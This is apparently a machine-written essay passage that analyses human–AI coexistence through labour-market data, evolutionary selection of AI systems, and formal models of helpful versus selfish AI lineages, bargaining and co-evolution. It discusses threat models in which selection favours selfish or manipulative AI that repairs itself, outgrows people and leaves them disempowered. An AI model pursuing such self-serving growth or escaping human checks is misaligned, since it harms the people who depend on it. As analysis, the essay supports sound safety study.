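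For workers, the equivalent of a season might be a new technology or a change in tastes that makes trained machines temporarily less useful. Suppose the number of workers relative to machines falls by 20% in a settled year and rises by 50% in a year of upheaval. An upheaval every second year would keep people in the market, but one every third year would not. This protection would weaken as AI improved. Firms could copy machines faster, so machines would exclude workers sooner, and if machines learned new work sooner than people did, upheavals would favour the machines.

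### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment data from 2026 don't show a general displacement of workers. The best-known evidence of a narrower effect is in *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their first estimate, in August 2025, was a relative decline of 13%. A relative gap doesn't measure how many jobs disappeared. If employment in less exposed jobs had grown by 10%, for example, a 19% gap would mean employment in exposed jobs had fallen by about 11%.

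Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. The 2025 analysis used payroll records to compare workers within the same firm, so a firm's general troubles can't easily explain the result. But interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies ended their pandemic hiring boom, just as ChatGPT appeared. If firms responded mainly by hiring fewer junior programmers, the same comparison would show a gap even if AI had no effect.

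Other data show smaller effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They ruled out average effects from chatbots of more than about 2% on pay or hours, but their data end before AI agents became common. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed American workers, but found tentative signs of slower hiring of young people.

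These findings can all be true if firms mainly hire fewer beginners and keep their experienced staff. The effect would then be large for a small group and barely visible in the average. In the 2025 payroll study, firms mostly adjusted the number of jobs and changed pay very little. In the wage models, by contrast, pay falls until everyone has work. In the short run, young workers' experience may therefore be closer to the ecological model, in which the number of places shrinks.

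## Mutual dependence and its limits

Machines could also become people's partners instead of their rivals. Soybeans feed sugar to bacteria in their roots, and the bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser. The partnership lasts partly because the plants give less support to bacteria that don't supply nitrogen. When Toby Kiers and colleagues stopped some of the bacteria from supplying it, in experiments published in 2003, those bacteria reproduced only about half as much. But soybeans in heavily fertilised soil can get nitrogen without the bacteria, and they house fewer of them.

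In his 1863 letter, Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us as we depend on animals. The soybean example suggests that this would require people to reward the machines that help them, and the machines to keep needing what people supply.

### Who selects the AI

Natural selection requires copying, variation and differences in how fast the variants spread. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets all three conditions. Companies run many copies of a model, successive versions differ, and some attract more users than others. No AI has to want to reproduce. For example, if people reward answers they believe to be true, models that repeat their users' mistakes may spread. Models that influence their users to keep using them may also spread.

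Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that selection directed from above need not produce the selfish drives of wild animals. Boudry, in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, compares AI to dogs, which people bred to be friendly and obedient. He expects developers to select for helpfulness even in a competitive race. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) accepts that Darwinian selection works in software as it does in living things, so the disagreement is mainly about who does the selecting.

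Developers clearly do most of the selecting among AI systems today, but they choose partly by what sells, so the market also selects through them. Breeders can also get traits they didn't want, as with pugs, which have trouble breathing because people liked flat faces.

Domestication also depends on continued control over breeding. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) calculate how far helpful AI could decline relative to selfish AI if that control ended and nothing else rewarded helpfulness. If helping people takes 5% of an AI's resources in each round of training and release, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems would fall to about 8% of its initial value after 50 rounds.

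### Helpfulness as insurance

Lo and Zhao then ask whether selection could favour helpful AI without a breeder. Their model follows lineages, groups of AI copies that share a trained model and infrastructure. In each generation, or round of training and release, a copy either uses all its resources to spread or spends some on a service for people.

Helping people slows an AI lineage's growth. It may make people richer, but they can then buy more chips for every lineage, including those that never helped. A helpful lineage therefore needs some advantage that its rivals don't share.

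In the model, this advantage comes from failures that hit all copies of a lineage at once, such as a power shortage or a flaw in the AI model they share. If people restore mainly the copies that helped them, helping works like insurance. Suppose copies that don't help increase by 50% in a normal generation, and helping reduces that output by 10%. Such a failure occurs in 2% of generations, after which people restore every helpful copy and no others.

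| Share of copies that help | Growth in a normal generation | Copies left after a failure | Typical growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | none | dies out |
| 20% | 47% | 20% | 41% |
| 100% | 35% | 100% | 34% |

The mixed lineage grows fastest in the long run, much like the insects that laid eggs on both high and low ground. In general, the share of helpful copies that selection favours is:

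$$\frac{p}{c} - \frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{2s-1} - \frac{1-p}{2s-1}\cdot\frac{h_A}{h_H}$$

Here p is the chance of a common failure and c is how much a copy loses by helping. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they reward help. The last fraction compares the lineage's ability to restore itself, h_A, with people's ability to restore it, h_H. The formula applies when s is above one half, and a negative result means selection favours no help.

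The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the protection that selfish copies get by mistake, and the third subtracts the protection that a lineage can provide for itself. The table keeps p at 2% and c at 10%.

| Accuracy of people's rewards | No self-repair | Self-repair at 10% of human capacity | Self-repair at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
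| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With these values, people have to be more than about 86% accurate to get any help, even from AI that can't repair itself. Once AI can repair itself about a fifth as well as people can, even perfect accuracy isn't enough.

The result also depends on copies acting independently. If all copies of a lineage did the same thing in each generation, the lineage couldn't insure itself with a mixture of behaviors, and the limit on self-repair would fall from about 20% to 0.6% of human capacity. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, which considerably weakens the case for insurance.

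Ordinary rewards work much better. If people can judge with 90% accuracy whether a copy helped, and helping reduces its normal output by 10%, a reward worth 12.5% of that output is enough for selection to favour help from every copy. Companies already earn money from useful models, while failures that destroy all the copies of a model are rare or unknown. Payment is therefore probably the stronger force at present, although it favours what customers will buy, which may not be good for everyone else.

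### How the insurance loses its value

A lineage can stop needing people by investing in its own backups. Suppose people are 95% accurate, helping them takes 10% of the lineage's resources, and each unit spent on helping yields nine units of restoration after a failure. If a unit spent on backups yields more than nine, selection favours backups alone, and the helpful share drops straight to zero rather than declining gradually.

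Population growth can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose each copy's ability to restore itself is 1% of what people can do for it. If the number of copies grows a little over 20-fold while people's total capacity stays the same, each copy's share of human help shrinks so much that even perfectly accurate rewards no longer favour helping. This incentive to help is lost permanently if AI can keep growing without people. Otherwise, failures keep reducing the number of copies, and helping can become worthwhile again.

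This dilution applies to help that only one copy can use, such as a replacement chip. A software fix can restore every copy at once, as Lo and Zhao assume in another version of the model.

People may also stop rewarding help accurately. Checking what an AI has done takes effort, but everyone benefits if AI becomes more helpful, including those who never check. In the model, people who check have fewer descendants than those who don't, and if the benefits are fully shared, checking eventually disappears. If checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread, but only once enough people do it.

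As a forecast, this is the least convincing part of the model, because it relies on natural selection over human generations. A government could use taxes to pay for inspectors within a few years. But companies and countries can also free-ride by leaving the checking to others, so the problem doesn't depend on human evolution.

### Some help may be too little

AI can be helpful enough to maximise its own growth and still not helpful enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity increases human population growth and selfish activity reduces it, with both effects becoming stronger as AI becomes more numerous. If there is no limit to AI's influence, the human population eventually declines unless:

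$$\text{helpful share} > \frac{\text{harm}}{\text{benefit} + \text{harm}}$$

If a selfish action does as much harm as a helpful one does good, at least half of AI activity must be helpful to offset the harm. In the earlier example, selection favoured at most 20% helpful activity, which is enough only if a helpful action does more than four times as much good as a selfish one does harm.

The outcome for people depends heavily on whether AI can survive without them. If AI can't restore itself at all, the human population never falls to zero in the model, because a shrinking population can restore fewer machines, and those machines do less harm. If AI can restore itself and outgrow people without their help, a decline in the human population can reinforce itself, because fewer people provide less restoration and AI then has less reason to help them.

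The outcome can depend on luck. In 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures occurred, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations in 52% of them. In one run, five failures in the first generation slowed the AI population's growth and gave the human population time to grow, and people did well. In another, with only one failure in the same period, the human population eventually declined towards zero.

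Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of parameters for AI that can't restore itself. AI was helpful enough in only 2.4% of them, but this rose to 36.4% when people paid a reward worth 20% of a copy's normal output. With more favourable ranges for failures, costs, accuracy and the share required, it rose to 99.7% even without a reward. Nobody has good estimates of the parameters, so these percentages aren't probabilities. The results suggest that restoration after failures is a weak reason to expect enough help unless several conditions are favourable together.

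### Bargaining with a stronger partner

Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion from bargaining theory. In the model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and each side accepts a deal only if it leaves that side at least as well off as no deal.

In Mohseni's model, people and AI may both prefer a peaceful deal to conflict, yet people could still end up worse off than before AI. Similarly, a shopkeeper may pay a protection gang because refusing would be worse, but would have been better off if the gang had never existed. People could lose out because an AI that competes for land, energy and materials can reduce what they would have left if bargaining failed.

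Suppose AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands. In Mohseni's model, people then need one third of all resources to be as well off as before AI. An AI that doesn't care about people will give them at most the fraction of its output that it would lose without them. If θ is the fraction it could produce alone, and x_h is the share of resources people need, a deal can leave both sides better off than without each other only if:

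$$\theta < 1 - x_h$$

With x_h at one third, θ has to be below two thirds. (The condition also requires that people need at least as much for their own well-being as the AI has to give them to keep their work and institutions going.)

| Output AI could produce without people | Largest share of resources it could give people without losing | Human well-being at that share (before AI = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
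| 0% | 100% | 150% |
| 50% | 50% | 123% |
| 67% | 33% | 100% |
| 80% | 20% | 71% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% |

Greater capability doesn't change this condition, which depends only on the AI's independence. An AI that becomes 100 times as capable produces 100 times as much both with people's help and without it.

The table shows the best that people could get, and they may get much less. Suppose failed bargaining would leave them half as well off as before AI. An AI with enough bargaining power could then offer them only about 13% of resources, and they would have no reason to refuse, even if the AI couldn't produce anything without them. In one illustrative scenario, the relationship stops benefiting people as soon as AI can produce about a third of its output alone. The timing depends on Mohseni's parameters, but the gap between a deal that could help people and the deal they actually get is more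 general.

People also don't bargain as one group. If several countries can supply the chips an AI needs, they can undercut each other until none of them gains from the deal. A small group that controls the whole supply does much better. In Mohseni's example, a group of 5% stays better off than before AI until the AI can produce more than 92% of its output alone. Everyone else depends on the AI's goodwill much earlier, mainly because the example gives them less bargaining power and more to lose.

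AI that cares about people could keep them well off without needing them. But suppose it always wants more resources, and those resources become ever more valuable to it, relative to their value to people, as it grows more capable. Then the care required approaches the maximum. Selection could also favor AI that cares less. If caring AI leaves people a third of its resources, AI that keeps everything spreads faster unless it expects to lose at least a third in penalties. Catching half of the selfish systems and taking 60% of their resources wouldn't be enough, because the expected loss is only 30%.

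### Why another model is more hopeful

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, finds that people and AI can settle into a stable partnership. A simplified version of the equations, with H for the condition of people and A for the development of AI, is:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = 1 - H + mA \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = 1 - A + mH$$

On its own, each side would settle at 1. If m, the benefit that each brings the other, is 0.5, both settle at 2 from any starting point. The partnership is stable because each side limits its own growth more strongly than the other side speeds it up. In the full model, governance adds to this restraint, which makes stability easier to achieve.

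The main difference from Mohseni's model is that m never falls. Chakraborty assumes that AI will keep depending on people for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission, whereas Mohseni assumes that this dependence shrinks as AI becomes more capable. Chakraborty also assumes that AI's growth limits itself. The hopeful result follows almost directly from these two assumptions, so it isn't evidence that they will hold.

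Chakraborty's simulations give less reason for optimism than the theorem. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and the remaining 7% to a state with little benefit. Domination was most common when AI started out highly developed. The theorem guarantees a single end state, but the simulations reached more than one, so they must fall outside its conditions.

Chakraborty's model shows a possible role for governance. On an index where 1 is close to ideal coexistence, moderate governance scores 0.99 and no governance scores 0.32. Excessive governance prevents domination but scores only 0.35 because it also suppresses useful AI. Chakraborty chose the parameters to illustrate these possibilities, so the scores don't show how much regulation is enough.

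### Law, property and indifference

People might also do well after AI no longer needs them. In Mohseni's summary, Hanson thinks it matters more for people and AI to accept the same law than to share values. People could then live on income from their property, much like pensioners, whose savings the law protects even though nobody needs their work. AI systems that trade with each other might also rely on secure property, which could make them less likely to weaken a law that protects everyone.

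In Mohseni's model, such a law has to threaten AI with a loss if it takes what people have. With the earlier numbers, if AI can produce 80% of its output alone, that loss has to exceed about 13% of its potential output. If AI doesn't need people at all, the loss has to exceed a third. Finding someone to impose the loss is the hard part. If other AI systems enforce the law, people depend on those systems' values.

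Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI the right to make contracts and own property, so that it can gain from repeated trade. Suppose an AI earns $10 a year from trading with people and discounts the future at 5% a year. The trade is worth $200 to it, so it would lose by seizing $150 and ending the relationship. If its yearly gain falls to $5, the trade is worth only $100, and seizing the $150 becomes profitable. According to Mohseni, Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AI, which might not need anything from people. Their proposal may therefore help most during the transition to such AI.

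Mohseni also summarizes Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them, for example by forcing them to work. Mohseni accepts that people would keep what they had if AI could get everything it wanted without taking their resources. The relationship would no longer be mutualistic, but people needn't be worse off than before AI.

Growth makes this more plausible, because people might need only a tiny share of a much larger economy. In Mohseni's model, if AI made resources 100 times as productive in human hands, 1% of them would be enough. But an indifferent AI would still lose something by leaving people that 1%, and people can't reduce their need for land and food indefinitely. Skylarks have declined across much of Europe because modern farming left them fewer places to nest and feed, even though most farmers have nothing against them. Barnett's argument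 is strongest if AI's needs are limited or it can meet them somewhere people don't live.

### Mitochondria and domestic animals

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted a long time. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in our cells, descend from free-living bacteria. Most of their genes moved to the cell's nucleus long ago, so they can no longer live alone, but the cell also needs them. The partnership can end if the cell stops needing them. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do the essential work they still performed.

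The relationship is different for domestic animals, because people control their breeding and care. Chickens are among the most numerous birds on Earth, but most live short lives that suit the farmer. A population can therefore be large without its members living well. If AI became the stronger partner in this kind of relationship, people might survive but would have little say in how they lived.

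Pets show that a stronger partner may keep a weaker one out of affection after it no longer needs its work. Most dogs no longer herd sheep or guard houses, but their owners feed them because they like them. Affection from AI could protect people in a similar way, but it would have to come from how developers build and select AI, since people would no longer have useful services to offer in return.
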